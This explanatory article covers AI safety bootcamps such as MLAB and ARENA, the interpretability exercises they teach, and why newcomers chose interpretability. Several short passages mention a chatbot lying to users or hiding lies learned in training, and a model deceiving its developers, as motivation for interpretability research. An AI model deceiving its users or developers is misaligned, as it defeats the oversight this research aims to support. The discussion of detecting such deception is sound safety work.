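# Engineering bootcamps and why so many new AI safety researchers chose mechanistic interpretability

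## The bootcamps, the research area and the two explanations

Engineering bootcamps in AI safety are full-time courses of two to six weeks that prepare people for technical work on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. Participants spend most of their time writing code, usually in pairs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California, ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) twice in 2022. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a London course that borrowed a good deal from MLAB, has since run eight times.

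Much of the code participants write analyses the internals of small language models. This is practice in mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal components and computations that produce it. Many newcomers to AI safety (people in roughly their first two years of technical work or training) went on to work in this area. The ease explanation is that they chose it because it needed few resources to start, had plenty of exercises and gave quick feedback. The importance explanation is that they chose it because they judged it among the most valuable ways to make AI safe.

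### Language models and three ways of working on them

A language model takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, it picks a token, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "bank" can reflect that "river" came before it. A simpler neural network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into its prediction.

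Programmers design this structure but do not write the model's behaviour, which depends on the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what each layer does. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct next token more probable. This produces a working model but does not give the developers a description of how it works.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply the description. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", even GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, tends to continue with "Mary". A researcher wants to know which parts of the model detect that John appears twice, and which parts then copy the other name. She records the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes the text), overwrites some of them and checks whether the answer changes. TransformerLens, an open-source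 Python library, lets her do this in a few lines of code. She can also practise on a toy transformer, a language model of one or a few layers, small enough to analyse by hand on cheap hardware.

An evaluation, or eval, is a test that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do, without necessarily looking inside it. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by rewarding its actions. In RLHF the reward comes from human preferences, and in RLVR it comes from an automatic check of the answer, such as running a program to see whether it works. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. ARENA teaches RL partly because it regards RLHF as the dominant alignment method today.

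Suppose researchers are worried that a chatbot lies to its users. Someone who works on evaluations builds situations that give the chatbot an incentive to lie and counts the lies. Someone who works on RL changes the rewards so that honest answers score better, and retrains the model. An interpretability researcher looks for the internal computation that determines whether the model answers honestly or lies. If she finds it, she may be able to catch a lie that the test missed, or one that training only taught the model to hide. The argument about importance depends heavily on whether she can find it.

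### The programmes since 2022

Redwood Research set up MLAB to teach machine learning to people interested in alignment, concentrating on the skills it thought most useful for reducing existential risk from AI. It ran MLAB in January and August 2022 and has no plans for another. Its programme the following winter, the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), was specifically about interpretability, which had not been MLAB's stated purpose.

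ARENA took over the teaching next. *ARENA 2.0*, by O'Rourke and McDougall, traces the programme's curriculum to MLAB, to a deep learning course by the researcher Jacob Hilton and to feedback from ARENA's first iteration. ARENA (2023) expected 15 to 25 people for the second iteration, in London offices it shared with SERI MATS, which pairs junior researchers with mentors. In *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) expected 10 to 15 people in person for the third iteration and another 20 to 40 online.

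Demand then outgrew the number of places. About 350 people applied for ARENA 4.0 in 2024. The ARENA 5.0 report also gives about 350 applications for that round, but the ARENA 7.0 report gives about 330. Applications fell to about 280 for ARENA 6.0, then rose to about 370 for 7.0 and 571 for 8.0.

| Programme | Dates | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| MLAB, first run | January 2022 | about 28 |
| MLAB, second run | August 2022 | – |
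| REMIX | winter 2022–23 | 30 to 50 planned |
| ARENA 1.0 | before May 2023 | about 5 full-time |
| ARENA 2.0 | 22 May–30 June 2023 | at least 16 |
| ARENA 3.0 | 8 January–2 February 2024 (planned dates) | 11 |
| ARENA 4.0 | 2 September–4 October 2024 | 33 |
| ARENA 5.0 | 28 April–30 May 2025 | 28 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 1 September–3 October 2025 | 27 |
| ARENA 7.0 | 5 January–6 February 2026 | 29 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 25 May–26 June 2026 | 27 started, 26 finished |

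The figures for the first MLAB, REMIX and ARENA 1.0 are best taken as approximate because the evidence for them is weaker than for the others. The figure of 16 for ARENA 2.0 counts only the people who answered questions in its exit survey, so the true number may be higher. ARENA (2026) scheduled a ninth iteration for 5 October to 6 November 2026, with around 30 places.

At least 170 people took ARENA in person from the second iteration to the eighth. That is not many. Applicants fill in a form, sit a coding test and go through an interview, and fewer than one in twenty of those who applied for ARENA 8.0 finished the course. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme. For the ninth iteration, it offers to cover travel, housing and food for the people it accepts, but does not offer a stipend.

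If low entry barriers drew people to interpretability, it was mostly because the free exercises were easy to access. McDougall and O'Rourke provided each set as a notebook for Colab, Google's service for running code on its own machines, so anyone can open the exercises in a browser. By the time of their report on ARENA 2.0, the exercise site had drawn more than 2,800 unique visitors, and over 300 people had joined a Slack group for studying the material remotely. Visiting the site doesn't mean finishing a week of exercises, but the material clearly reached far more people than the classroom did. An account of why newcomers chose interpretability therefore has to include people who never attended a bootcamp.

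### What else could have drawn people in

In the ease explanation, "ease" means that interpretability is easy to start, even though it is hard to learn. ARENA calls its interpretability week arguably the most technically demanding part of the curriculum. But a newcomer can find a well-tested exercise, run it without renting expensive hardware and learn within minutes whether an idea was right. An area that is simple to understand can still lack a clear first task for beginners.

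The importance explanation is that newcomers chose interpretability because they believed it was among the most valuable kinds of safety work. The explanation could be correct even if they were wrong about that, or believed it for poor reasons, for instance because everyone around them seemed to believe it.

At least three other causes could have produced the same crowd of newcomers.

Applicants may have favoured interpretability before they arrived. ARENA advertises mainly through AI safety channels, and for its fifth and sixth iterations it favoured people who could show substantial engagement with technical AI safety. Eight of the 28 participants in ARENA 5.0 were already alignment researchers. The advertising may also have attracted people who liked interpretability. The calls for applicants to the second, third and ninth iterations all offered the interpretability exercise about Mary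 and John as a sample of the course material, and readers who found it exciting had more reason to apply. None of this explains where the preference came from, but it means that the interests of ARENA's graduates are poor evidence of what ARENA changed.

Mentors and jobs may have mattered too. A newcomer needs a supervisor for a first project and soon needs funding for a second. Interpretability had senior people who were visible and willing to help. For example, all three guest speakers in the interpretability week of ARENA 7.0 came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. But the available jobs were not all in interpretability, and a graduate who simply followed the vacancies might well have ended up in evaluations. ARENA lists Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute among the places where its alumni work as engineers, and all three are known for testing models. One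 participant in ARENA 2.0 went to an evaluations team at OpenAI.

Another explanation is enjoyment. Some people like taking a mechanism apart, and a small model they can figure out in an afternoon makes a good puzzle. Enjoyment is easy to confuse with ease, since both depend on quick feedback. But ease should matter less as a person gains experience, while someone who loves the puzzles may keep working on them for a whole career.

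### What each cause predicts

The five causes have different implications for timing, for what happens when good exercises on another topic appear, and for whether newcomers differ from experienced researchers.

| Cause | When interest should rise | If good exercises on another topic appear | Newcomers and experienced researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | After tutorials appear | Some newcomers should move to the new topic | Newcomers should lean more towards interpretability |
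| Importance | When persuasive arguments or results appear, possibly before any tutorial | Little should change | Both should lean towards it about equally |
| Applicants' prior preference | Before the course begins | People already on a course should mostly stay put | Participants should resemble the applicants whom the course turned away |
| Mentors and jobs | When mentored places and posts open | Little should change unless posts open as well | Both should follow the openings |
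| Enjoyment | After people first try the work, so usually after tutorials appear | People should move only if they like the new exercises as much | Both should lean towards it, even those who doubt its importance |

The timing test is weaker than it looks because researchers tend to write tutorials for the areas they think matter. In its calls for applicants, ARENA credits the field's growth both to the research papers in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits series and to open-source work by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who also wrote much of the teaching material. If interest rose after the tutorials came out, that fits the ease explanation, but it also fits a version of the importance explanation in which many people first met the argument in a tutorial. A rise before the tutorials would be more informative, because the tutorials could not have caused it.

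New exercises on another topic provide a better test, and ARENA came close to running one when it added a week on evaluations in autumn 2024. But it added the week both because it thought evaluations had become a crucial field and because it knew of no high-quality teaching material on safety evaluations. If newcomers then moved towards evaluations, the exercises may have drawn them, or they may have noticed the same change in the field that ARENA had. A clean test would need excellent new exercises on a topic whose reputation had not changed, and nobody has run one. It would also be ambiguous if newcomers stayed with interpretability, because the first version of a course usually has bugs and they might only have been avoiding the worse exercises.

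Comparing newcomers with experienced researchers has its own problems. Someone with five years in a speciality has reasons to stay that have nothing to do with its importance. And if the experienced researchers have changed their minds, newcomers may not have heard yet. A gap between the two groups would then reflect that delay more than the effect of easy exercises.

Nor do the explanations exclude each other. A person who wants to do the most good has to ask how valuable a problem is and also how likely she is to get anywhere with it. Roughly:

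expected contribution = value of progress × chance of making it

Suppose a newcomer values progress on evaluations at 10 and progress on interpretability at 8. She thinks she has a one-in-four chance of a useful result within six months in evaluations, and a one-in-two chance in interpretability, where the tools and exercises are ready. Her expected contribution is 2.5 in evaluations and 4 in interpretability, so she picks interpretability. She based her choice entirely on impact, but the exercises determined which area came out ahead. If evaluations had equally good teaching material, and her chances there also rose to one in two, she would switch because her expected contribution there would be 5.

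She might honestly say in a survey that she chose interpretability because she could help most there, and a reader would count her answer as support for the importance explanation. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how many newcomers were like her and would have chosen another area if it had offered as many exercises in 2022.

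## What a beginner does in the interpretability exercises

Beginners get much of their introductory teaching from two exercises, both of which TransformerLens' maintainers list among the tutorials a beginner should try. In one, the learner finds the part of a small model that copies repeated text. In the other, she works out which parts of GPT-2 lead it to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

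### What TransformerLens does

Nanda wrote the library in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and finding little open-source software for looking inside a model. Programmers already had good tools for training and running models, but a program that only runs a model returns the prediction and discards the intermediate numbers. To get those numbers, they had to find the right place in the model's code and intercept them.

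With TransformerLens, the user loads a model by name (version 3.0 supports more than 9,000) and runs it on some text. The command `run_with_cache` returns the prediction and all the activations, each stored under its own name. For example, `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` is the attention pattern of the first layer, which the library numbers 0.

Every attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position in the text, a head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head copies from each position. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. When Nanda ran GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2, on a 33-token passage, the stored entry for layer 0 held twelve of these tables, one per head, each with 33 rows and 33 columns.

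The user can also change the numbers. Each name marks a hook point, where the model normally passes its activations on unchanged. A hook is a short function that the user attaches there. When the model reaches that point, the function receives the activation, and if it returns different numbers, the model continues with those. In TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the function that switches off an attention head is three lines long, and the key line sets the head's numbers to zero.

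Nanda removes head 8 of layer 0 in TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. (His commentary says head 7, but the code removes head 8.) On a sentence from the GPT-2 paper, this raises the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token, from 3.999 to 5.453. A learner who runs the code has done a small experiment on the inside of a language model. She may not know what head 8 does, but she knows that the model does worse on this sentence without it.

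### Finding and removing an induction head

The copying exercise uses a toy transformer with two attention layers. It leaves out the simpler network that normally processes each position after attention, because a model can copy without it. *Induction experiment*, code from an ARENA hackathon, builds such a model with twelve heads per layer, so the learner has 24 heads to search.

The beginner starts with fifty random tokens, as do Nanda's demo and *Opening the box*, which is part of arena-in-12-weeks, an unofficial study guide with no named author. She repeats them once, giving the model a 100-token input. Because the tokens are random, patterns learned from English text can't help the model predict the second half, so if it predicts that half correctly, it must be copying from the first.

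The loss at one position is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that is certain and right has a loss of 0. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the model spreads its bets evenly, each token gets a probability of 1/50,000 and the loss is

ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats

where a nat is simply the unit that natural logarithms give. Over many random sequences, no model can average below this on the first copy. Suppose a model tries, by giving half the vocabulary 1.5 times its fair share of the probability and the other half only 0.5 times. When a favoured token comes up, the model saves ln 1.5, about 0.41 nats. When one of the others comes up, which happens just as often, it loses an extra ln 2, about 0.69. On average it ends up 0.14 nats worse off than if it had guessed evenly. A model trained on English tends to do worse than the minimum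 for this reason, since it keeps betting on common words.

The minimum loss depends on how many different tokens the sequence is sampled from. Nanda's demo samples from 9,000, so a learner who runs it should compare her result with 9.1 nats.

On the second copy, the loss can fall almost to zero except at the first token, because nothing before that token shows that a repeat is coming. A perfect copier would therefore still average about 10.8 / 50 ≈ 0.2 nats over the second copy. When the learner plots the loss against position, she sees a high plateau and then a sudden drop around the halfway point.

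Which head is responsible? Number the positions from 0 and let T be the length of the random sequence, here 50. The token at position 70 is the same as the token at position 20. To predict position 71, the model needs the token that followed last time, and that token is at position 21. A head that does this job should therefore look from position 70 to position 21. In general, from position i in the second copy it should look at position

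i − (T − 1)

which is 49 places back. Researchers call a head that does this an induction head. If the library adds a marker at the start of the text, every position shifts by one, but the distance of 49 stays the same.

The toy model needs two layers because finding position 21 takes two steps. In the first layer, a head that always attends to the previous position records at position 21 which token came before it. In the second layer, the induction head at position 70 looks for a record that matches the token at 70. It finds the match at 21 and raises the probability that the model predicts the token there.

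To find the induction head, the learner takes each head's stored attention pattern and averages the weight it puts 49 places back. A head that spread its weight evenly over the text so far would average about 0.014, while a perfect induction head would average 1. When Nanda ran this test on GPT-2 Small, head 5 in layer 5 stood out among the model's 144 heads. The learner can confirm that she has the right head by plotting its attention pattern, which has a bright diagonal stripe.

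But an attention pattern only shows which tokens a head attends to. To check that the model relies on the head, she attaches a hook that sets its output to zero and runs the gibberish again. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the full model's loss is 11.6 on the first copy and 0.5 on the second. Without the head, the loss stays at 11.6 on the first copy but jumps to 7.2 on the second. Removing the head took away much of the model's ability to copy, but made no difference on the first copy, where the model was already doing badly.

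The comparison between the two halves makes the result informative. In Nanda's experiment on head 8, the loss rose by 1.45 nats, so the model's typical probability for the right token fell to less than a quarter of what it had been. This is a large effect, but it reveals almost nothing about what head 8 does. Part of such an effect may arise because later layers have never received a row of zeros in that place and handle it badly, rather than because the head's information is lost. A beginner may also underestimate a head's importance, because if the toy model has several induction heads, the others may keep copying after she removes one.

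### Activation patching on two names

The second exercise uses a small but real language model. The model should complete "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to" with "Bob". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because linguists would call Bob the indirect object of the sentence. The learner pairs this clean sentence with a corrupted one, "Bob and Alice went to the store and Bob gave an apple to", where the answer should be "Alice".

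She needs a single number for how much more likely the model is to predict one name than the other. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. She subtracts the logit of "Alice" from the logit of "Bob". A difference of 3 makes Bob e³ ≈ 20 times as likely as Alice, and a negative difference means that Alice is more likely. The measure ignores the probability of other words, such as "the" or "them", which she isn't studying.

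Then comes the patching. She runs the clean sentence and stores all the activations. She runs the corrupted sentence and records the logit difference. Finally, she runs the corrupted sentence again, but uses a hook to overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run. If the answer swings back towards Bob, that activation carried information about who should get the apple. The score is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

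where each term is a logit difference. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

These numbers are invented, for a twelve-layer model. The clean logit difference is 4 and the corrupted one is −3, so the denominator is 7. In every row but the last, the learner copies everything the model is carrying forward at one word, just before one layer.

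| What she copies from the clean run | Patched logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The name before "gave", before layer 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| The final "to", before layer 0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| The final "to", before layer 9 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| The output of one head at the final "to" | −1.6 | 0.2 |

The clean and corrupted sentences differ only in the name before "gave", so copying the clean activations at that name before the first layer must turn the corrupted sentence back into the clean one. The final "to" is the same in both sentences, so copying its activations before the first layer can't have any effect. But by layer 9, copying the activations at "to" restores most of the answer. Between those layers, the model must have moved the information from the name to the end of the sentence, where it makes its prediction. The learner can then copy the output of one attention head at a time to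 see which heads moved it.

In the main TransformerLens demo, Nanda gives GPT-2 Small a sentence about John, Mary and a bottle of milk, and gets logit differences of 4.276 on the clean version and −2.738 on the corrupted one. He then patches every position before every layer, which takes 204 runs for 17 tokens and 12 layers. The information stays at the repeated name through the early layers, and heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the final word.

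The difference in size between 4.276 and −2.738 may be partly due to GPT-2 Small's initial bias towards "John" over "Mary". The bias is about 1.3 logits, enough to make John 3.7 times as likely if nothing else favours either name. A beginner who looked only at the clean result would attribute some of this bias to the model's processing of the sentence. The subtraction in the score removes it. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, Nanda deals with the problem by running four sentences in two versions each, with each name as the right answer in one version. The averages are 3.55 and −3.55.

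In that second notebook, Nanda reads off the prediction after each layer and finds that GPT-2 Small can't do the task at all until layer 7. Attention in layer 9 then supplies almost all of the performance, mostly through two heads, which attend to the right name and seem to copy it. Layers 10 and 11 make the answer worse. One head in layer 10 makes the wrong name about seven times more likely, and Nanda says he isn't sure why.

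These two notebooks bring a beginner close to research because the exercises reproduce one of the field's early results. The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research traced a circuit, a group of 26 heads that together perform the task. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

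### What makes the exercises easy to start

The hardware is free or nearly free. TransformerLens' quick-start example runs GPT-2 on an ordinary processor. The saved run of Nanda's main demo also used one, although he advises readers to select a graphics processor (GPU). According to arena-in-12-weeks, the required patching work fits on a T4, a GPU that Google lends to Colab users for free. The guide suggests smaller batches of sentences if the T4 runs out of memory.

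This is true only for small models. Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for a different interpretability library, has the learner look for induction heads in a Google model with about 7 billion parameters. It needs at least 24 gigabytes of memory, and a T4 has 16. A newcomer who wants to study the kind of model that people worry about will soon need a bigger machine.

Cheap hardware probably doesn't explain much by itself, since testing a chatbot over the internet doesn't require a GPU either. Earlier interpretability exercises also needed less hardware. One set in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread asks the learner to write out the individual weights of attention heads by hand, including those of an induction head, which requires a good grasp of matrix multiplication but no computer. TransformerLens made it possible to check an idea by running code.

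Checking is also fast. GPT-2 Small has around 120 million weights, and a run takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Nanda's map, which uses 204 runs on 17 tokens each, therefore takes a little over 800 billion operations. A laptop processor can do tens of billions a second, so it should finish the map in about a minute, and a GPU should need only a few seconds. Smaller experiments, such as removing one head, finish almost instantly, so a learner who has misunderstood something can find out and try again while she still remembers her reasoning.

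One experiment takes a minute, but learning takes much longer. In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, a learner reports spending about eight hours on a similar exercise, mostly on ARENA's material on the topic. One person's report is weak evidence, but a working day seems a more realistic estimate for the first exercise than an afternoon.

The learner also knows that there is something to find. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes one ARENA author's fixed order of work, which is to start with something concrete, replicate it, then turn the replication into exercises. Someone has therefore already found the answer before the learner starts. On the toy transformer, mathematics determines part of that answer. The loss on the first copy can't average below ln 50,000, and the stripe has to appear 49 places back, so if it appears 50 places back, her code has a bug.

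Having exercises with known answers seems to give interpretability a bigger advantage over other safety topics than cheap hardware does. Suppose a beginner writes a test of how often a chatbot lies and gets 12%. Nobody can tell her whether that is right, because the result depends on which situations she chose and what she counted as a lie. She might have learned a lot or measured nothing. The learner who finds the stripe knows she got the right answer. A course could write exercises with clear answers on other topics, so interpretability has this advantage partly because its exercises were written first.

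Published solutions make getting stuck less of a setback. The ARENA tutorials come with solutions and plenty of code to copy, and the hackathon code also refers to files of automatic tests. The arena-in-12-weeks guide tells learners to open the solutions notebook when stuck and then work out the result again in their own words. How many do the second step is unknown. A person studying alone benefits most, because she has no teaching assistant and one broken line of code could otherwise hold her up for the rest of the week. But because solutions are available, a finished notebook is weak evidence that its owner could have written it.

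The prerequisites take the most time. The learner has to program in Python and handle arrays with four dimensions (sentence, position, head and the numbers inside the head) without mixing them up. She also has to know what a transformer does at each step. The third iteration of ARENA began with five days on fundamentals, and in the interpretability tutorials the learner first writes GPT-2 from scratch. A learner with no machine learning experience needs well over a week of full-time work before she looks for her first induction head.

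A learner who follows ARENA needs most of this preparation whether she chooses interpretability or alignment science. *New ARENA material* announces eight further exercise sets on these subjects and lists the chapter on building a transformer as a prerequisite for all of them, while the introduction to interpretability is useful for only some. Once she has done this preparation, induction heads are the obvious next topic. Other courses have adopted the induction heads exercise too. BlueDot Impact's *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a unit of an online course, includes it among the main resources and makes the exercise about the two names optional.

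Even well-prepared beginners run into technical problems. Version 3.0 of TransformerLens renamed many hook points, so older code may need a compatibility mode. If a hook function crashes halfway, the hook can stay attached and affect the next experiment without the beginner noticing. Sentences of different lengths have their final words in different positions, which breaks comparisons between them. Tutorial warnings about these problems help, but beginners tend to see that a warning matters only after they have ignored it.

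TransformerLens' *Getting Started in Mechanistic Interpretability* says that "the bar for entry is low". That is true for someone who can already program and has built a transformer, but rather optimistic for anyone else. With that background, a beginner can get a first result within hours, at no cost.

### Where the exercises stop

By the time the learner opens the notebook about names, its author has already made most of the difficult decisions. He has picked a behaviour that GPT-2 Small reliably shows, a measure that isolates the choice between the two names, and a corrupted sentence that differs from the clean one in a single word. He also knows the result. In the TransformerLens notebook, Nanda admits to cheating a little when he reasons about how the model might work, since he has read the paper. He also says he is skipping much of the paper's rigour to find suggestive evidence quickly.

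A researcher with a new question has to make these decisions alone, and she can get them wrong without noticing. The choice of corrupted sentence is one example. Both of our sentences need a name at the end, so any component that detects that a name should come next will have nearly the same activation in both runs. Patching it changes almost nothing, and its score is close to 0. Her map would show a blank there even if the model couldn't do the task without that component. To find it, she would have to think of comparing the clean sentence with one that doesn't call for a name.

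Patching also doesn't show how the important components connect. The learner may know that one head matters in layer 8 and another in layer 9 without knowing whether the second uses anything from the first. The 26 heads in the Redwood paper fall into seven groups with different jobs, and working out those jobs took more involved methods than those in these two notebooks.

Even the toy transformer is harder to explain completely than the exercise suggests. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard account on a two-layer, attention-only model. Causal scrubbing is a strict way of testing an explanation. If some detail of the input shouldn't matter to a component under that explanation, the researcher swaps in activations from other inputs that differ in that detail and checks whether the model performs as well as before. The researchers began with a simple hypothesis close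 to the account above, in which one head records the previous token and another searches for a match. They then identified the important components and computations, but their hypotheses were still not fully specific or fully understandable to a human.

Random tokens also hide some of what induction heads do. In ordinary text, a word may appear many times with something different after it each time. In the simple account, the head attends to whatever followed the word before, but the account doesn't specify which occurrence. Saanum (2025) found that some heads use the tokens before the word to select the continuation that is likely to follow. The exercise can hardly ever reveal this. If a learner draws fifty tokens from 50,000, there is only about a 2.5% chance that any two match, so nearly every token in the second half has exactly one earlier copy. A head that uses the preceding tokens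 would therefore produce the same stripe as one that doesn't.

The exercises are still worth doing. The guide arena-in-12-weeks even asks learners to finish their patching work by giving one reason the result might not generalise, which is a good habit to teach early in any course. But a learner can complete both exercises and pass every test without practising how to decide what to investigate or how to tell when an explanation is complete.

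The tools make some next steps much easier than others. Nanda shows that a learner can search for induction heads in DistilGPT-2, a version of GPT-2 with half as many layers, by copying his code and changing the model's name. She can run her own experiment within minutes of finishing his. She could do the same with dozens of other models and get a new picture with a stripe in it each time, but she would still have to work out for herself whether any of them was worth having.

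## What the people who built the courses said

The exercises are easy to start, but that doesn't prove newcomers came because of them. The people who wrote the exercises and ran the courses have offered explanations, sometimes while recruiting applicants and sometimes while looking back on a course. They know firsthand why they taught interpretability. They are usually well placed to infer why newcomers took to it, but they haven't measured this.

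### Shlegeris on MLAB, May 2022

Buck Shlegeris helped prepare the MLAB curriculum at Redwood Research and explained it in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, the organization's call for applicants to the August 2022 course. He wanted participants to write many small programs instead of reading papers or trying to reproduce them in full, because that way they would find out much sooner whether they had understood something.

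This is an argument for short exercises on any topic, and the first MLAB also used them for image models, training algorithms and RL. Three of the 17 items in its outline for the three taught weeks are about interpretability, one in each week.

Some participants in the first MLAB were surprised that the main curriculum had so little about alignment. Shlegeris answered that alignment research on machine learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so a course might as well teach the systems directly. He made an exception for interpretability. He thought stressing it throughout was a good way to learn how models work, and he expected this understanding to help with several kinds of research.

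In Shlegeris's view, a participant who spent a day studying GPT-2's internals was learning how the model works, and could use that later to design evaluations or train models with RL. He didn't claim that interpretability was the most valuable area, or that people chose it because it was easy. His reasoning gives very little support to the importance explanation and some indirect support to the ease explanation, since a topic that suits small programming tasks will get more room in a course made of them.

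He expected to teach transformer interpretability more systematically in August because Redwood's staff had been researching it since January and had more opinions about it. So the teachers' own research also partly determined what participants would practise. Redwood Research hired three participants from the first MLAB and made an offer to a fourth. About two thirds of the 28 participants were students who couldn't take a job straight away, so four of the nine or so who could got offers. Anyone who wanted to work in AI safety therefore had a good reason to learn what Redwood was working on, whatever they thought of the exercises.

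MLAB's exercises can't have drawn many people who didn't attend. Three readers commented under the announcement that they would like to have the material, and one of them later added that it wasn't public. People wanted exercises before free ones were widely available, but these readers were asking for a general machine learning course, so their comments don't show demand for interpretability in particular.

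### The REMIX organisers, October 2022

Five months later, Shlegeris and three co-organisers were recruiting for REMIX. In *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) told applicants that the work was both easy to begin and important.

They didn't expect any experience with interpretability. An applicant needed basic Python, a common library for handling arrays of numbers, and linear algebra. If she didn't know how a transformer worked, she would build one beforehand using preparatory material. The training took a week, and then she would start doing research. It included both beginner's exercises described earlier, with induction heads on Tuesday and the two-names exercise on Friday.

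The organisers also pointed out that experiments on a model are unusually easy to control. A researcher can rerun a model with one word of the conversation changed, which a neuroscientist can't do with a brain. Hardly anyone had explored the large questions, such as how similar different models are internally, so the organisers thought it plausible that participants would make important discoveries.

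They called mechanistic interpretability "one of the most promising research directions for helping prevent AI takeover". They hoped researchers would eventually be able to tell a system that is helpful for the right reasons from one that is deceiving its developers, even if the two behave identically in training.

The organisers recruited so many people at that moment partly because newcomers' work had become easier to check. A field can take in many newcomers only if its experienced researchers can spot bad work without redoing it. Previously, the organisers had no clear standard for judging a proposed explanation of a model's behaviour, and they expected a large group to produce unreliable research. Causal scrubbing gave them automatic tests for these explanations. The tests could only reject explanations, not confirm them, but they made reviewing the work of 30 to 50 people look manageable.

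Shlegeris described the decision more cautiously. He estimated that the research would be worth the resources it took, but he saw strong reasons to doubt this, so the decision rested partly on the value of training people and learning to run large projects. He also worried that Redwood had chosen behaviours to study because they were easy to explain, though he still thought the work looked good.

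The announcement by Nadeau and colleagues supports both explanations, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. They wrote about the easy experiments and the danger of AI takeover on the same page. They also wrote that Redwood would pay for applicants' housing, travel and time, and included a Redwood researcher's comment that the work was really fun and like figuring out an alien species. The announcement was meant to attract applicants, so its enthusiasm isn't surprising. But it also includes a long passage on why the research might turn out not to be useful, which is more surprising in an advertisement and is a reason to think the organisers meant what they wrote about the importance of the research.

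### Nanda's open problems

Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) is a sequence of posts mainly for people new to the field, who could use it without getting into a course. It begins with a guide to getting started.

Nanda began his introduction with why the field mattered. Like the REMIX organisers, he wanted to be able to tell a helpful model from a deceptive one. He also had a scientific motive. It offended him that programs could write English at a human level when nobody knew how to write such a program by hand. He discussed how easy it was to get started only after giving these reasons. The field was young, with many easy problems left, and beginners didn't need much experience to make progress on interesting problems.

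But he used a different standard when he picked the problems. He told readers that he had favoured concrete ones on which newcomers could most easily make progress, and that he had left out many less concrete directions that could have a large impact. He graded the problems from A to D. An A problem should take a beginner with the basic skills between a few days and two weeks. A C problem could fill an internship of two or three months, and a D problem was only a rough idea that she would have to develop.

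In one group of problems, the learner trains a small model to do arithmetic and works out its method, such as how a one-layer transformer adds two five-digit numbers. Nanda recommended these as practice because the right answer is clear, which makes them much easier, but he said they were also less useful. A beginner could therefore have chosen interpretability because Nanda convinced her it mattered, then spent her first month on a problem he had included mostly because beginners could solve it.

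Nanda's advice supports both explanations, but for different decisions. He recommended the field because he thought it was important, and individual problems because he thought they were easy. If his readers followed this advice, a count of beginners working on arithmetic in toy transformers would show that they liked easy problems, but not that ease had brought them to interpretability.

Nanda also encouraged people to treat a failed project as useful training, and pointed them to Jay Bailey's spreadsheet of all the problems, where they could leave contact details and find collaborators. Someone working alone could get a question, advice on how to tackle it and possibly a partner without applying for anything. In July 2024, Nanda added a note saying that he no longer recommended the sequence as a reliable source of problems worth working on, though it stayed online.

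### O'Rourke and McDougall, 2023

O'Rourke and McDougall, who ran the ARENA 2.0 bootcamp, gave the most direct statement of the view that new researchers chose interpretability because it was easy to get into. They wrote in their report that "part of the reason" interpretability was popular with them was the abundance of educational material from programmes like ARENA.

O'Rourke and McDougall named one cause of interpretability's popularity among new researchers, the amount of teaching material, which is only one part of what "ease" means here. They left room for other causes and didn't estimate how much this one explained. Their statement doesn't cover why experienced people work on interpretability. They didn't cite a survey or a count of newcomers, and they didn't say that people who came for the material thought the work unimportant.

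They gave separate reasons for having taught so much interpretability. They wrote that it has good feedback loops, that people can research it without much prior knowledge or computing power, that it has many open problems, and that it helps to convey many of the hardest parts of current alignment research. Most of these reasons are about how easy interpretability is to work on, but the last is about what a learner gets out of the exercises, much as Shlegeris had argued the year before. They did not claim in the list that interpretability was the most valuable area, although the list ends in "etc." and they may have thought it unnecessary to say so.

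They also wrote that interpretability took up "a very large fraction" of the time, but they were comparing it with other alignment agendas in the exercises and reading groups. The course as a whole looked more balanced. Of the 24 days in the four taught chapters, eight went to transformers and interpretability, including the time spent building a transformer, and seven went to RL.

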